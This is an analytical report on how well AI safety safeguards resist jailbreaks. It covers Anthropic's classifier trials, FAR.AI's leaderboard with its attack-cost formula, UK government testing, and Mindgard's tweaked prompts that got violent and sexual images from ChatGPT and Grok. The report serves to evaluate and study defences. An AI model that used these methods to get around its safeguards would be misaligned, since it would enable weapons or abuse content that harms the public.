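| System | Red-team attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
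|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute, using about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, but the gain in security is less certain. At the first generation's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The differences between the three newer systems could easily be due to chance. Skilled attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

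Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Their own version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the new design. The average also doesn't show which users are refused. If one conversation in 200 concerned advanced chemistry or biology, and all the refusals occurred in those conversations, the filter would stop one in ten of them. Some of those refusals would be correct, but a working chemist might still find Claude frustrating.

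### The price of a jailbreak

Anthropic's trials cover only Anthropic's models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 known techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

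The 360 harmful requests are split equally among five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. Testers first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it passed again, on all 72. It counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set.

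| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one domain, and nearly half were for Gemini. Newer models were not always safer. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

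An average price is a poor guide to what an attacker would spend, because an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations on one idea are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled someone who tries combinations in random order, screens each on eight requests and tests the promising ones on 103. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R,

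where c is the price of one attempt, s is the average chance of passing the screening, n is the number of combinations, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and R is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs two cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the screening, 20 in 1,000 pass both tests and R is 2. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average and spends about $35.

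By this measure, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 (chemical weapons) and $206 (cyberattacks) for Grok, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses the simple average instead, which gives $24 for Grok on cyberattacks. It also states that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". That is wrong by the study's own standard, because no combination was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

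Both sets of prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### How much the zeros prove

Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using this method would have to spend more than $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for either Claude or GPT, if one exists. The figure is a statistical lower bound and is the same wherever the search found nothing, so it can't be used to rank Claude against GPT. The search could also have missed many jailbreaks. If the 1,000 combinations were a simple random sample, finding no jailbreaks would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations.

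The test counted a reply as a success only if three automated judges agreed. A comparison with human labels for 600 replies showed that the judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology, while wrongly counting 2.3% of failures as successes. If they missed a third of successes for every biological attack, even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must be lower for some attacks, because the test found ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Missed successes are less likely to explain the results for Claude and GPT, because reviewers read 200 replies from earlier versions of those models and found no jailbreaks.

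A simpler explanation for the biology results is that all four companies filtered requests before the model answered. When the researchers sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, each company's service blocked at least 80% of them before the model generated anything. Anthropic's service also blocked every request in the other domains at this stage. OpenAI's blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks but few about explosives. The researchers still found no universal jailbreak for explosives in GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI must have had other effective safeguards there.

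The judges checked whether a reply was detailed and relevant, not whether it was correct. A later BBC investigation, *Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* (Cawley, December 2026), reported that jailbreaks had produced instructions for explosive devices from both models, and that licensed experts had shown the instructions to work. Models from Google and xAI had also done badly in FAR.AI's test.

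### Government testers and new attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The effort needed to jailbreak systems had risen sharply, at least for biological misuse. One system took an expert 10 minutes to break with a publicly known attack. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. One team compared only these two systems, so the roughly fortyfold increase does not establish a general trend. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, calls time a "pretty rough metric". He also shows that progress can be narrow, citing a model that took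 about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests.

The institute found that a model's general ability hardly predicted its resistance. It compared scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the success of attacks from a public competition. Differences in ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements mainly to companies' investment in specific defences such as separate classifiers. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, since all four models were their makers' flagships but only two withstood the attacks.

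The institute broke every system it tested, while FAR.AI could not break two of its four models. They tested different models, and the institute's experts could also spend hours devising an attack for one system. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them on every model would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an automated search produced the attack that usually got past Anthropic's filters. FAR.AI's results therefore show only that recombining known tricks was not enough to break those two models in July 2026, a real but limited improvement.

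The institute argues that imperfect safeguards are still worth having because they delay misuse, giving governments and companies time to prepare while a dangerous ability is available only in a few well-defended models. FAR.AI's findings expose a weakness in this argument. An attacker who fails with Claude can move to Grok, so the delay depends on the least protected model that is good enough for the task.

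### Violent and sexual images from ChatGPT

Safeguards on explicit images have performed worse this year. In early May 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, made a small change to a widely circulating prompt to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. ChatGPT responded with images of injured, bound and naked people, some of which suggested sexual violence. The prompt contained no request for any of this content. Mindgard's founder called it "perfectly innocent-looking", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* (2026).

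Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI that month and received an automated reply. The researchers think OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but minor changes to it got past the block. After the BBC asked about the images in June, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against "this type of prompt". Mindgard replied that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing images. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July, reports that a follow-up audit found the same behaviour. Mindgard, which could only judge from outside, suspects that OpenAI added a simple classifier and left the image model's underlying tendencies unchanged.

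Mindgard also got sexual and violent images from Grok with the same prompt. When a reporter tried it for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard said success could take several attempts. Neither account gives the number of attempts or failures, so the case shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often. Mindgard sells this kind of testing and benefits from alarming results, though the BBC reviewed examples of the ChatGPT images.

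The problem may extend beyond one prompt. In October, *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported that researchers had found another way to get nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models.

### Weapons first, copyright untested

Developers have sensibly put their strongest defences where a failure could kill many people. Anthropic's published trials cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and FAR.AI added explosives and cyberattacks. Neither organisation reported a result for copyright from these tests.

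Timm and colleagues reason that a model with weak safeguards on weapons probably has weak safeguards elsewhere, since developers have worked hardest on weapons and hacking. However, strong safeguards in those areas do not imply strong safeguards in others. Claude Fable 5's perfect score is weak evidence of whether it would recite a novel, just as five hours of resistance on biology did not prevent a 10-minute jailbreak on another subject.

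Anthropic could write a constitution for copyright, but it would probably be harder to enforce. The UK institute notes that a category of requests may be easier to defend against when it has few harmless uses. Few people need instructions for spreading a nerve agent, while students, reviewers and translators have good reasons to ask about the text of a book. A classifier that considers the whole conversation might detect someone extracting a novel piece by piece, though Cunningham and colleagues did not test this.

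Researchers have tried both kinds of attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues used it to test the first-generation classifiers, and attackers needed an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks for weapons questions. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly complete novels from the same model. They may have used a service without those classifiers, but the classifiers' rules covered only weapons, so they gave no grounds for blocking a novel.
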